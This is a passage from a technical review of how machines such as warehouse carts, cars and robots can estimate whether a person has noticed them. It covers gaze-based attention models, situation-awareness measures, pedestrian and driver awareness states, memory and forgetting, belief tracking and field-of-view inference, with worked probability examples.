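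A worker is reading labels on a shelf while a main aisle opens 60 degrees to her side. Picking the right item has an importance of 0.7 and avoiding collisions 0.3, and all the weights are 1. The shelf scores 0 for effort, 1 for expectancy and 0.7 for value, a total of 1.7. If carts use the aisle fairly often, it scores −0.667 for effort, 0.666 for expectancy and 0.3 for value, a total of about 0.3. If she has never seen a cart there, expectancy is 0 and the total is −0.37. If a cart then arrives quietly, salience adds 1 and raises the total to 0.63, well below the shelf's 1.7, so she will probably keep reading. A flashing light adds 4 instead, for a total of 3.63, and should draw her eyes whether or not she expected a cart.

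The formula predicts looking quite well. Wickens, Sebok and Bzost report a correlation of 0.85 between its predictions and how pilots divided their gaze in a realistic 747 cockpit. Eisma, Eijssen and de Winter (2022), in *What Attracts the Driver's Eye?*, found a similar pattern when 20 people watched videos from a simulated automated car. They looked at the left mirror just before the car moved left and at the speedometer when the road was quiet. An instruction to monitor speed or nearby vehicles also changed where they looked.

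Some versions of the formula drop salience and effort. *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, which applies the formula to anaesthetists, describes one that uses only expectancy and value. This version suits a trained person who knows where things are likely to happen, but it predicts few looks towards a machine that nobody expects, however close it is.

Expectation also affects whether people notice. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, pooled 25 flight-simulator studies in which something went wrong, such as another aircraft entering the runway. Pilots missed 48 per cent of the truly surprising events, usually the first in the experiment, and 29 per cent of those that followed an earlier problem. For events outside the window, the figures were 50 and 23 per cent. The 50 per cent figure may be too high, because many of those studies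 used a cockpit display that drew pilots' eyes down. For events inside the cockpit, surprise made no difference.

De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite research suggesting that drivers who are scanning for cars can look at a cyclist and then drive into them. They also cite an analysis of British accident data in which "looked but failed to see" was the third most common type of accident.

A machine should therefore start from a lower estimate in places where people do not expect it. In the earlier example, a glance raised the estimate from 0.30 to 0.63. If only one worker in ten has noticed a cart on its first day in a new aisle, the same glance raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.31.

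A flashing light makes a machine more salient, but people can look at something without noticing it. In Deng's experiment, 59 people looked at photographs that AI had edited and judged whether each one was altered. Larger edits drew more of their gaze, but whether people recognised an edit they had looked at depended much more on how well it suited the scene than on its size. They were more likely to miss a dog replaced with a cat, for example, than one replaced with a toaster. Searching for edits on a screen is very different from meeting a cart at work, but the result suggests that a cart that blends in with ordinary warehouse equipment could attract a glance and still go unnoticed.

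### Finding out what someone noticed

To check an awareness estimate, researchers need to know what the person had noticed. In the most common method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), an experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screen and asks what was there. A driver might be asked where the nearby cars were, and the experimenter checks the answers against the simulator's record. Endsley designed the technique for aviation, and others have adapted it to driving.

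*Modeling Drivers' Situational Awareness from Eye Gaze for Driving Assistance* (Biswas, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) identifies two problems with SAGAT. An answer shows what the driver knew when the screen went blank, but not when she learned it. A warning system needs that timing because a warning is useful only before she notices. Each freeze also interrupts the drive, so an experimenter can ask only a few times.

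The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze. The experimenter asks questions aloud while the person keeps working, and records both the answer and the time it takes. A quick, correct answer suggests that the person already had the information in mind. But the question itself can prompt the person to look for the answer. A driver who is asked whether there is a cyclist behind her may check the mirror and answer correctly about a cyclist she had not noticed until then.

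A third method, Daze, shows the driver an on-screen question about something the car has just passed, such as whether they noticed any emergency vehicles. It works on real roads, but the driver has to look away from the road to answer.

Researchers can also ask people to rate their own awareness, but people can't report what they don't know they missed. After the head-up display study, 56 per cent of the drivers said they had often been aware of the lead car when its lights came on, and 8 per cent said rarely. On average, the drivers had missed one brake light in six.

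### Twenty drivers, eighty drives

To learn when drivers noticed each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist, Biswas and colleagues asked them to press a button each time. Twenty licensed drivers wore a virtual-reality headset with eye tracking and drove through simulated towns using a steering wheel and pedals. The wheel had four arrow buttons on the left for vehicles and four on the right for pedestrians and two-wheelers. A driver who noticed a pedestrian to her left, for example, pressed the left arrow in the right-hand set. The software treated each road user as unnoticed until a button press matched it, and as noticed after that unless it left the driver's view for a while and came back.

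The drivers completed 80 drives of about four minutes each. Every route included at least one hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out behind a turning vehicle. The simulator usually introduced only one new road user of each kind from each direction, so it was clear what each press referred to. When it was unclear, people reviewed the recording and used the driver's gaze to choose the most likely match, so some labels depended partly on the signal they were supposed to test.

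Button presses also come slightly after the moment of noticing, and a driver who forgets to press counts as unaware. Someone who must report every road user probably searches harder than an ordinary driver, so inattentional blindness may be rarer in this experiment than on a real road.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the labels. Its input was one picture with the outline of every road user and another with dots where the driver had looked over the last 10 seconds, with the most recent dots brightest. The researchers left out saccades, the rapid eye movements between resting points, because people take in almost nothing new during them. The network labelled each pixel as noticed, unnoticed or background, and each road user got the most common label within its outline. The researchers trained the network on 64 drives and tested it on the other 16, whose drivers were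 not in the training data.

They compared it with three alternatives. One always predicted "unaware". Another predicted "aware" if the driver's gaze had touched the road user's outline in the last 10 seconds. The third, an earlier method by other researchers, used hand-designed features, such as the position of the gaze relative to the object.

| Method | Correct answers | False-aware errors, as a share of unnoticed road users | "Unaware" answers that were wrong |
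|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unaware" | 53% | 0% | 47% |
| Gaze touched the outline | 47% | 46% | 59% |
| Hand-made features | 65% | 31% | 34% |
| Learned network | 72% | 23% | 27% |

The gaze rule did worse than a method that ignores the driver completely. Drivers had not noticed 53 of every 100 road users in the test, so always answering "unaware" gets 53 right. The gaze rule answers "aware" only for road users that the driver's gaze touched. Each of these answers gains a correct answer if the driver had noticed the road user and loses one if she had not. The rule got about six fewer right per 100, so drivers reported noticing fewer than half of the road users their gaze had touched.

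There are several likely reasons why the rule called road users noticed when the driver had not reported them. Drivers look along the road most of the time, so their gaze crosses whatever is there, and the rule required only a single touch, however brief. Drivers also took a moment to press after seeing a road user, who still counted as unnoticed until then. The rule made the opposite mistake too, calling road users unnoticed when the driver had reported them. The driver may have seen them in peripheral vision or more than 10 seconds earlier, or the measured gaze may have landed just outside a small outline.

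The published figures for the gaze rule are inconsistent. If 53 per cent of road users were unnoticed, the error rates in the table would give an accuracy of about 34 per cent, not the reported 47. Either way, the rule is less accurate than always answering "unnoticed", which would be right 53 per cent of the time.

The network is much better, but its errors would still matter in a car that warns drivers. Out of 100 road users, it would identify about 41 of the 53 that the driver had not noticed, miss the other 12, and give about 15 needless warnings. A system that always answered "unaware" would miss none, but it would give 47 needless warnings, and drivers would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

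The researchers also varied the length of the gaze history. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent with 5 seconds and was 69 per cent with 20 seconds. With the longer history, more of the network's "unaware" answers were correct (78 per cent), but it identified only 57 per cent of the unnoticed road users, down from 77 per cent, presumably because it treated old looks that had not led to noticing as signs of awareness. Including saccades reduced accuracy to 67 per cent.

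The 72 per cent accuracy also depends on perfect outlines of the road users, which the simulator supplied. When the network got an ordinary camera image and had to find the road users itself, accuracy fell to 54 per cent, and it caught only 29 per cent of those the driver hadn't noticed. A real car would use separate detection software, whose performance would probably fall between these extremes. The network also judged each moment on its own, so it had no record of a car that the driver had noticed 15 seconds earlier and not looked at since.

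### Requests to take over

Two 2026 systems, one by Sharma and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues, identify the object a driver is looking at. Deng and colleagues call the point of gaze "the most direct and powerful indicator" of a driver's visual attention and a window onto awareness. But a car that treated the identified object as noticed would be equating looking with noticing, and errors in measuring gaze would make its inferences less reliable.

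Cars with Level 3 automation drive themselves under certain conditions and ask the driver to take over when they can't continue. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes requests that combine visual signals, sounds and vibration. A driver who has been reading must notice the request, look up and understand the traffic before they can steer safely.

Drivers need more time to understand the traffic than some takeover requests allow. *Understanding drivers’ situation awareness in highly automated driving* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which 39 people had 3 seconds, 10 seconds or as long as they wanted after a request. Those who could choose took 10 to 13 seconds on average to feel aware enough, and took longest in heavy city traffic. SAGAT scores were highest with 10 seconds. With only 3 seconds, people mostly looked through the front window, so a driver could respond promptly and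 still not know about a car coming up behind.

In the driving-simulator study *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), drivers with better situation awareness responded faster to takeover requests, especially in their first, reflexive reactions. How well they then drove depended more on their spare mental capacity.

Both studies measure what drivers know about the road and how they respond, so they don't show whether a slow driver noticed the request late or noticed it at once and needed time to understand the traffic. A louder alert might help in the first case, but the second calls for an earlier one.

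## Keeping track of what a person has seen

Haug and colleagues' software scores each camera frame on its own, so a worker who glanced at a cart two seconds ago and has turned back to her shelf gets the same score of 0 as a colleague who never turned round. To tell them apart, the cart has to store information about the earlier glance.

The simplest approach is to store whether the person has seen the machine yet. *Context-Based Pedestrian Path Prediction*, a 2014 paper by Kooij, Schneider and colleagues from the carmaker Daimler and the University of Amsterdam, used this has-seen state to predict whether a pedestrian would stop at the kerb or walk out in front of a car.

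### Walking or standing

The software watches one pedestrian, who means to cross the road, through a pair of cameras behind the windscreen of an approaching car. It assumes that he is either walking at his own steady speed, v, or standing still. If x is his position across the road, then from one frame to the next:

walking: x(now) = x(before) + v + noise

standing: x(now) = x(before) + noise

With these two equations alone, the software can detect a stop only after several measurements were inconsistent with walking, and by then the person has already stopped. To predict the stop, Kooij and colleagues added four yes-or-no states.

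| State | Meaning | What the car measures |
|---|---|---|
| Collision course | The two will come dangerously close if neither changes speed | The smallest distance between them if both carry on as they are |
| Sees the vehicle | The pedestrian is looking at the car now | The direction of his head |
| Has seen the vehicle | He has looked at the car at some point so far | Nothing directly |
| Near the kerb | He is where people stop if they are going to wait | His distance from the kerb |

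In the model, the chance that a pedestrian switches from walking to standing depends on whether he is on a collision course with the car, has seen it, and is near the kerb. Each of the eight combinations has its own switching probabilities, which the researchers estimated from recordings. In those recordings, pedestrians stopped only at the kerb and only if they had seen a car on a collision course, so a stop becomes likely only when all three conditions are true. Whether he is looking at the car now affects the prediction only by changing whether he has seen it. The model therefore treats a pedestrian who checked the car two seconds ago and is now watching his feet as equally likely to stop as one who is still looking at it.

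The software can't determine these states with certainty, so it keeps a probability for each combination of them. Eight small neural networks, each trained on heads facing a different direction, provide evidence of which way the pedestrian's head is facing. If the head is far away or in shadow, all eight respond weakly and the frame barely changes the probabilities. The training data counted a pedestrian as seeing the car when his head pointed within 45 degrees of the camera, so "sees" here means only that he is facing roughly toward the camera.

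### One frame at a time

For each new frame the software carries out three steps.

In the predict step, it works out what each state should be now, given its estimates for the previous frame. Someone who was looking at the car is probably still looking, and someone on a collision course is probably still on one. The has-seen state follows a fixed rule:

has seen now = has seen before OR sees now

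In the update step, the software compares the predictions with new measurements of position, head direction, closest approach and distance to the kerb. It then uses Bayes' rule to raise the probability of the combinations that fit the measurements.

The collapse step keeps the calculation manageable. A pedestrian who could be walking or standing in each frame has two possible histories after one frame, four after two, and about a million after 20. The software therefore sums the probabilities over the previous frame's states, keeps only the totals for the current frame, and merges its predictions of the pedestrian's position into one for walking and one for standing.

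A simplified example shows how the predict and update steps change the has-seen state. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the pedestrian has seen the car, which includes a 5 per cent chance that he is looking at it now. From one frame to the next, a person looking away has a 5 per cent chance of starting to look, and a person who is looking has a 90 per cent chance of continuing.

The predict step raises the probability of "has seen" to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24. Of that, 0.0925 is the chance that the person is looking now, and 0.1475 is the chance that he looked earlier but is not looking now. The head detectors then give a response that is four times as likely if he is facing the car as if he is not. The new estimate is (4 × 0.0925 + 0.1475) / (4 × 0.0925 + 0.1475 + 0.76), or about 0.41.

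If the next frame is equally strong evidence that the person is not looking, the estimate drops to about 0.27. Real looks usually last longer than one frame in this example, so a look detected in only one frame was probably a detector error. Under the rule, a person who has seen the car always counts as having seen it, but the estimated probability that they saw it can still fall if later evidence suggests the look was not real.

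### When errors add up

A weakness of the OR rule is that a single false "sees" makes "has seen" true. Suppose a pedestrian never looks at the car, but a head detector wrongly reports a look in 5 per cent of frames. If the errors in different frames are independent, the chance of no false report in 20 frames is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 0.36. The software therefore has a 64 per cent chance of recording that he has seen the car. Twenty frames last 1.25 seconds at the 16 frames a second that Kooij and colleagues' camera recorded. After 60 frames, the chance is 95 per cent.

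Frames are not independent, and real models don't treat them as if they were. A pedestrian whose hood confuses the detector in one frame will probably confuse it in the next, so errors come in runs. Kooij and colleagues' software links "sees" in each frame to its value in the previous frame, so a run of similar frames counts as one continuing look instead of many separate ones. Suppose false looks still take up 5 per cent of frames but last five frames on average. The chance of at least one in 20 frames is then about 22 per cent, compared with 64 per cent if frames were independent. Over 60 frames it rises to 49 per cent, so even with linked frames, a false-aware error becomes more likely the longer a machine watches someone who has not noticed it.

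Designers could count a look only if it lasts several frames. That would remove many detector errors, but it would also discard real glances. It would not help with inattentional blindness, since the children who missed the gorilla looked at it for as long as those who noticed it.

Kooij and colleagues found that uncertain readings of head direction had a small effect. In some recordings of pedestrians who crossed without looking, head direction was hard to read, so the software could not rule out that they had seen the car. As they neared the kerb, it overestimated the chance that they would stop, and its position error rose briefly. The estimate recovered when they reached the kerb without slowing down, because this was evidence that they had not seen the car. Other systems rely more heavily on evidence from movement.

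### What the has-seen state was worth

The researchers tested the model on 58 recordings of four men at eight locations, averaging about seven seconds each. Drivers and pedestrians followed instructions. The score was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned, about a second ahead, to the pedestrian's actual position. Higher scores (closer to zero or above it) are better, and a model that scores 0.7 higher assigned about twice the probability.

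| What happened | Motion only | With all four states | With all four states and exact head direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision course, car not seen, crossed | −0.59 | −0.61 | −0.57 |
| No collision course, car seen, crossed | −0.49 | −0.53 | −1.08 |
| Collision course, car not seen, crossed | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.32 |
| Collision course, car seen, stopped | −1.26 | −0.33 | −0.12 |
| Collision course, car seen, crossed anyway | −0.13 | −0.90 | −3.67 |

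Nearly all the gain is in the fourth row, where the pedestrian saw the car and stopped. There, the full model gave his true position about two and a half times the probability that the motion-only model did. Its position error was up to 39 centimetres smaller, and the researchers point out that a difference of 30 centimetres can determine whether a pedestrian is in the car's path. The full model uses the pedestrian's awareness to predict whether he will stop and the kerb's position to predict where. Without the kerb's position, the score was only −0.70.

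The extra states did not help in the most dangerous ordinary case, where the pedestrian walks out without having seen the car. The full model scored slightly worse than the motion-only one, though the researchers treat the two as similar. Braking for anyone walking towards the car's path would have been the right response to these pedestrians, without estimating awareness.

The last row shows how the software fails when it assumes that a person who has seen the car will wait for it. The training data had no examples of a pedestrian who saw the car and crossed anyway, so the software predicted that he would stop. When the researchers replaced the detectors' output with head directions marked by hand, the score fell from −0.90 to −3.67, a drop to about a sixteenth of the probability. The more accurate head directions made the prediction worse because they raised the estimated probability that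 he had seen the car, and therefore that he would stop. They also worsened the predictions in the second row, where pedestrians who had seen the car crossed safely in front of it.

Kooij and colleagues consider a very low score useful because it is a sign that the pedestrian is behaving unusually, and a warning system could then fall back on a simpler model. But a car has to wait a second to check a one-second prediction, and at 50 kilometres an hour it travels 14 metres in that time.

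### Adding the driver

*Driver and Pedestrian Mutual Awareness for Path Prediction and Collision Risk Estimation* (Roth, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) extended the model to include the driver. The pedestrian keeps the same states, and the driver gets matching ones for whether she sees the pedestrian, whether she has seen him, and whether the car is at the distance where she would brake for him. The two share one collision-course state, which is true if their paths would bring them within 2.6 metres of each other. Both has-seen states use the OR rule.

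The researchers staged 93 encounters on two empty public roads, with four trained drivers and four pedestrians. They told the pedestrians either to watch the car continuously or to face forward and not look at it, and gave the drivers similar instructions. The cars travelled at about 20 kilometres an hour. In the encounters meant to end in a collision, the driver stopped in time, and the researchers replaced the end of the car's recorded path with the path it would have followed without braking.

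The software predicted where the pedestrian and the car would be 1.5 seconds later. When neither changed motion, a model that assumed constant speed had the smallest average position error, 65 centimetres for the pedestrian and 52 for the car. The models with awareness states usually did better when someone stopped or braked. As in the earlier study, they did worse than the models without those states when a pedestrian crossed despite having seen the car. The loss of accuracy was limited because each new measurement showed that he was still walking.

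Roth and colleagues also compared two ways of measuring where the driver was looking, an eye tracker and the direction of her head. For pedestrians, they had only head pose. Eye tracking raised the software's estimate of the probability that attentive drivers had seen the pedestrian, but it did not improve the predicted path of the car. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to the memory in the has-seen state, which stays true once a single frame has set it, so more precise readings in later frames add nothing. When drivers were looking elsewhere, the two versions had similar rates of wrongly inferring that they had seen the pedestrian.

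The comparison was also easy for head pose, because the drivers either stared at the pedestrian or looked away from him, and the road had nothing else to look at. Roth and colleagues expect eye gaze to matter more when several road users compete for the driver's attention, so it is unclear from their data whether a car in real traffic needs an eye tracker.

Modelling awareness improved collision warnings more than path prediction. At a threshold that gave false alarms in 1 per cent of safe moments, a model that tracked only the pedestrian's awareness predicted 18 per cent of collision moments 1.5 seconds ahead. Adding the driver's gaze and the car's distance from the crossing point raised this to 27 per cent. All the models with awareness states predicted nearly every collision up to 0.75 seconds ahead. In that time, a car travelling at 20 kilometres an hour covers about 4 metres and can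 stop if it brakes hard. At 50 kilometres an hour, it covers about 10 metres but needs about 12 to stop, even with no delay in braking.

### Gaze without a has-seen state

Newer predictors often replace hand-built states with a neural network that learns from recorded movements. The virtual-reality study of pedestrians and automated shuttles, *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, presents one called GazeX-LSTM. An LSTM processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. GazeX-LSTM uses the last two seconds of a person's path, speed, distance from the shuttles and gaze direction to predict where they will walk in the next two. It has no explicit state for whether the person has seen a shuttle, and its input leaves out any look made more than two seconds ago.

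The 51 participants wore headsets with eye trackers and walked across a simulated Dutch shopping street while one or two shuttles approached at 15 kilometres an hour. This gave 537 usable trials, and the researchers tested the network on people whose data it had not been trained on. The contextual information in the table below is the angle of approach, the number of shuttles, whether the shuttle would yield, and whether it had a sign on its front showing what it would do.

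| Information added to path, speed and distance | Average error over 2 seconds | Error after 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.09 cm | 23.90 cm |
| Head direction (best version) | 7.03 cm | 23.78 cm |
| Whether the person was looking at a shuttle | 7.14 cm | 24.12 cm |
| Gaze direction (best version) | 6.81 cm | 22.95 cm |
| Context | 6.90 cm | 22.66 cm |
| Gaze direction and context | 6.62 cm | 21.88 cm |

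Gaze and context together reduced the average error by about 7 per cent and the final error by about 8 per cent, or two centimetres. Head direction barely helped, so it could not replace gaze in this experiment.

Gaze direction improved the predictions, but knowing whether a person was looking at a shuttle, which is the input to a has-seen state, made them slightly worse. Gaze direction probably helped because people look where they are about to walk. The researchers likewise suggest that gaze indicates where a person is going, since it improved predictions one to two seconds ahead more than very short ones. Awareness also varied little in this experiment. Participants knew that every trial included a shuttle, and they looked at the shuttles for about four seconds on average before crossing. If nearly everyone has seen the shuttle, recording that doesn't help distinguish one person from another.

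Gaze improved path prediction a little in the study, but the results are of little use for recognising a person who has not noticed the machine. The gaze data also came from headset trackers accurate to about one degree, which a shuttle on a real street would not have.

### Forgetting

Under the OR rule, a worker who saw the cart at nine still counts as having seen it at noon. This is harmless in a kerbside encounter that lasts a few seconds, but it is a problem for a warehouse cart that passes the same people all day.

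A small change to the rule allows for forgetting. Let r be the chance that someone who knew about the cart one step ago still knows. Then, treating the current look as independent of earlier ones:

P(has seen now) = P(sees now) + [1 − P(sees now)] × r × P(has seen before)

If r is 1, nobody forgets and this is the OR rule. Suppose instead that half of the workers who have seen the cart lose track of it within 30 seconds. If the estimate is 0.90 when a worker turns away, it falls to about 0.71 after 10 seconds and 0.23 after a minute. It rises again if the worker glances back at the cart.

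Choosing r is the difficult part. *Inferring Belief States in Partially-Observable Human-Robot Teams* (Kolb and Feigh, 2024) provides some of the evidence that people forget what they have seen. In the study, people played a cooking game with a robot partner and could see only the counters within a short distance in front of them. The game stopped every 30 seconds so that players could answer two multiple-choice questions, such as where the nearest tomato was. The researchers excluded 12 of the 42 players for ignoring the task.

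One program recorded everything each player had seen, assumed they remembered it all, and predicted their answers to questions asked every 30 seconds. Its average score was between 55 and 75 per cent, with half a point for near misses. Players usually saw the changes that mattered soon after they happened but, the researchers write, "seemingly not always recalled" them. The study doesn't give a rate of forgetting, because some of the mismatch between predictions and answers may come from players misreading the scene, and the questions weren't timed to what each player had seen.

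The driver-awareness network described earlier did worse with a 20-second gaze history than with a 10-second one, but forgetting is only one possible reason, so this result doesn't give a forgetting rate either. Forgetting also probably depends on the person's task and on how often carts pass, so a value of r measured in one warehouse may be wrong for another.

### From "has seen" to "believes"

Some robots keep a record of what each person believes about the surroundings, because someone who has seen an object may be wrong about where it is now. For example, a worker sees a cart parked by the loading dock and then goes behind a rack. While she is there, the cart drives to the end of her aisle. Her has-seen state is still true, but she expects the cart to be at the dock, so she is in as much danger as someone who never saw it.

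To keep this record, the robot usually works out which of the objects it knows about are in the person's view, then updates the person's list for only those objects. If the cart drives off while the worker is behind the rack, the robot updates the cart's position in its own list but not in hers. The difference means she has a false belief about where the cart is, which the robot can take into account when it acts.

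When a robot fails to see something, its record of what a person believes can also be wrong. In Kolb and Feigh's game, a player put a plate down on a counter where the robot could not see it. The robot still recorded that the player was holding the plate and that the player believed this. Limiting the robot's view nevertheless made no significant difference to its overall score. In the same study, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, predicted players' answers from the record at least as well as handwritten rules did.

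Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, applied the idea in a simulated house. A person comes home to find that someone has moved most of the objects, and walks from room to room while a robot follows. The robot estimates the person's direction of view from the hips and shoulders, because head direction is unreliable across a room. When the person reappears after being out of sight, the robot works out a plausible route between the two sightings and assumes that the person saw everything in view along the way. A cart could use the same method for a worker who goes behind one rack and comes out from another, estimating whether she could have seen the cart from each point on her likely route.

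The robot estimated where the person thought each object was, with an average error of about 0.36 metres. Giving the robot perfect object detection, body pose and routes did not reduce the error, much of which came from the simulator. The simulated person noticed everything in view, remembered it, and matched objects to memories the same way the robot did, so the test shows only that the robot can compute what such a person would believe. Kolb and colleagues suggest replacing "seen" with a confidence value that depends on how far an object was from the centre of view and how long it was visible. They also note that nobody has collected data on what people know about their surroundings in a realistic home or workplace. Choosing a rate of forgetting would also require such data.

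Planning software can use these records to prevent false beliefs. A research group at LAAS-CNRS, a robotics laboratory in Toulouse, has developed a series of task planners for robots that share work with people. An action a robot performs while its partner is away may leave the partner with a false belief. The planner in *Anticipating False Beliefs and Planning Pertinent Reactions in Human-Aware Task Planning* (Favier, Shekhar and Alami, 2023) is meant to anticipate such beliefs and react when they would harm the task.

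The group's next planner estimates what the robot and the person will each believe over every course of action it considers. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes how the robot can choose when to tell the person something, or delay an action until the person is there to see it. If a cart with such a planner had to leave the loading dock while the worker was behind the rack, it could send a message to her headset or wait until she came out and could see it go. Waiting takes time and a message interrupts her, so if she would not cross the cart's route anyway, the planner could leave her with the false belief that it was still at the dock.

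Shekhar and colleagues tested their planner in two domains and call the experiments preliminary. According to LAAS-CNRS's page on Rachid Alami, he and Gabriele Sartor presented another planner, *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner Integrating Agents Expectations*, at a workshop in Dublin in June 2026. Like the pedestrian models, these planners depend on judging whether someone who could see an event noticed it. If the worker comes out from behind the rack while reading her headset, she may miss the cart driving off in full view and go on believing it is at the dock.

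## Inferring awareness from how people act

A cart often has a poor view of a worker's face because she has her back to it or is too far away, but it can usually track how she walks. If a worker who had noticed the cart would probably slow down before the main aisle, then one who doesn't slow down is less likely to have noticed it.

Suppose the estimated probability that a worker has noticed the cart is 0.60 as she nears the corner. Nine in ten workers who have noticed the cart slow down there. One in ten of the others slow down anyway, to read a label or shift a box. If she keeps her pace, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14. If she slows down, the estimate rises to about 0.93. Kooij and colleagues' software made the same inference about pedestrians at the kerb.

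### The worker who sees the cart and walks on

That calculation assumes that nearly everyone who notices the cart will wait for it. Suppose instead that half of the workers who notice it don't intend to wait, because they know carts stop for people. Those workers will walk on as often as workers who haven't noticed it.

| Worker | Probability before the corner | Chance of keeping her pace | Probability after one observation | Probability after two |
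|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has noticed, will wait | 0.30 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Has noticed, will not wait | 0.30 | 90% | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Has not noticed | 0.40 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The awareness estimate now falls only from 0.60 to 0.45 after the first observation and to 0.43 after the second. It will never fall further, however long the cart watches her, because the second and third kinds of worker behave identically. The cart has to slow down for both, but a warning would help only the worker who has not noticed the cart.

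People who know a vehicle is coming often show little sign of it. In *Gentlemen on the Road* (Lee, Rhee and colleagues, 2020), 37 people crossed a virtual street while a self-driving car approached and stopped early, stopped late or did not stop. Most participants must have known about the car, because the researchers had told them not to let it hit them and they could hear its engine start. Even so, their heads mostly pointed forward when the car was close, although "forward" covered a 180-degree arc and would have included many sideways looks. Participants turned their heads most often when a large car failed to yield. Lee and colleagues also cite a field study in which pedestrians rarely looked at a car until it "misbehaved" by approaching aggressively without slowing.

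### Obstacles that cannot give way

A person's path is usually good evidence of whether they have noticed a stationary obstacle, such as a box, because people rarely walk into one knowingly. *Collision Risk Assessment via Awareness Estimation Toward Robotic Attendant* (Koide and Miura, 2020) describes software for a robot that would accompany people with dementia and warn them only about obstacles they had not noticed. Because such a robot follows the person, it rarely sees their face. The software's neural network takes a series of overhead maps centred on the person and produces one map of likely collisions and another of where the person will walk next.

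Training the network required many examples of people walking into things, which the researchers could not safely stage. They assumed that someone unaware of an object behaves as if it did not exist, so they took recordings of ordinary walks from four public collections and drew virtual obstacles on the paths. A person who had crossed empty floor now appeared to walk into an unnoticed box. After training on 2,000 such sequences, the network detected about 30 per cent of coming collisions at 10 metres and over 80 per cent at 4 metres, about four seconds' walk.

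The researchers also tested the network on four students, whose glasses blocked their view of a light cardboard box on the floor. The students walked into the box on 10 of 15 walks, and the network predicted all ten collisions at distances of 10, 5 and 1 metres. On the five walks without a collision, it gave false alarms in 5 of 15 checks. But if the glasses worked, the students were unaware of the box on all 15 walks and missed it five times by luck. The test therefore shows how well the network predicts collisions, but not whether it can recognise someone who has seen the box.

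The assumption behind the training data also fails for a cart that stops for people, because a worker who has noticed the cart and expects it to stop may walk as if it weren't there.

### What she wants and what she knows

People infer what someone wants and what they know at the same time by watching how they move. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) modeled this inference mathematically. In one example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

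The model applies Bayes' rule to everything that could have produced an action:

P(beliefs, wants, sight, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, wants) × P(new belief | sight, old belief) × P(sight | situation) × P(old belief, wants, situation)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. From right to left, the terms are how plausible each combination was beforehand, what the person would see from where they stand, how that would change what they believe, and how likely they would then be to act as they did. The model assumes that people usually choose the action that best serves what they want but sometimes choose a worse one, and that each step takes a little effort.

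Sixteen people watched 73 short animations of this kind and rated what the walker wanted and what he had believed at the start. The model's answers correlated with their ratings at 0.91 for wants and 0.78 for beliefs. A simpler version, which assumed that the walker already knew where every truck was, had a correlation of about zero for beliefs, as expected, but it also dropped to 0.72 for wants. A rule that based its ratings directly on the direction of movement did about as well as the full model on beliefs (0.77) but worse on wants (0.62). In a second experiment, 176 people inferred where three food carts stood from the path of someone who could see them. The full model's correlation with their answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

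The result for the simpler version applies to the worker at the corner. Software that assumes everyone has seen the cart would infer that she is assertive, while software that assumes everyone who sees it will wait would infer that she hasn't seen it. To tell which is true, the software needs separate evidence about what she wants. For example, if she has looked straight at carts and stepped out in front of them all week, she has probably seen this one too.

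These correlations measure agreement with people's guesses about an animated triangle. The triangle had no beliefs, so the guesses could not be right or wrong. The model also assumes that the walker can see in all directions and notices everything in his line of sight, which rules out inattentional blindness.

### Estimating how much a person can see

Fu, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *In View or Out of View?*, dropped the assumption of all-round vision. Their robot estimates how wide a person's field of view is from what the person does, then moves into or out of sight. It treats the field of view as a cone around the direction the person faces, and keeps a probability for each possible width, w. After each action by the person, it updates these probabilities:

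b(w) now ∝ P(action | history, w) × b(w) before

The middle term comes from a model of how someone with a view of that width would act, given everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a robot in a kitchen is estimating the width of a cook's field of view and considers 30, 60 and 90 degrees equally likely. It assumes that she goes to an item she needs nine times in ten if she sees it and one time in ten if she does not. She needs a plate that is 40 degrees to one side of where she is facing, which she can see only if her view is 90 degrees wide. She walks off in another direction, so the probabilities of the three widths become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. She then fetches an onion that was 20 degrees to one side, which she could see with a view of 60 or 90 degrees but not 30. The probabilities are now 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09, so her view is probably about 60 degrees wide.

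The cook may also have ignored the plate because she was doing something else. Fu and colleagues warn that a robot must infer a person's task and field of view together, or it may attribute an action to the wrong cause.

The robot uses the estimate to adjust a plan from existing software, which ranks the possible actions. It gives each action a score and picks the lowest:

score = −log P(action under the original plan) + λ × (expected share of the next few moments spent in view)

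The designer chooses λ. A positive value penalises being seen, a negative one rewards it, and zero leaves the original plan unchanged. Suppose the plan gives fetching meat a probability of 0.6 and washing a plate 0.4, and the robot would be in the cook's view 20 per cent of the time while fetching meat and 80 per cent while washing the plate. With λ at −1, the scores are 0.51 − 0.2 = 0.31 for the meat and 0.92 − 0.8 = 0.12 for the plate, so the robot washes the plate, which has the lower score. With λ at +1, it fetches the meat.

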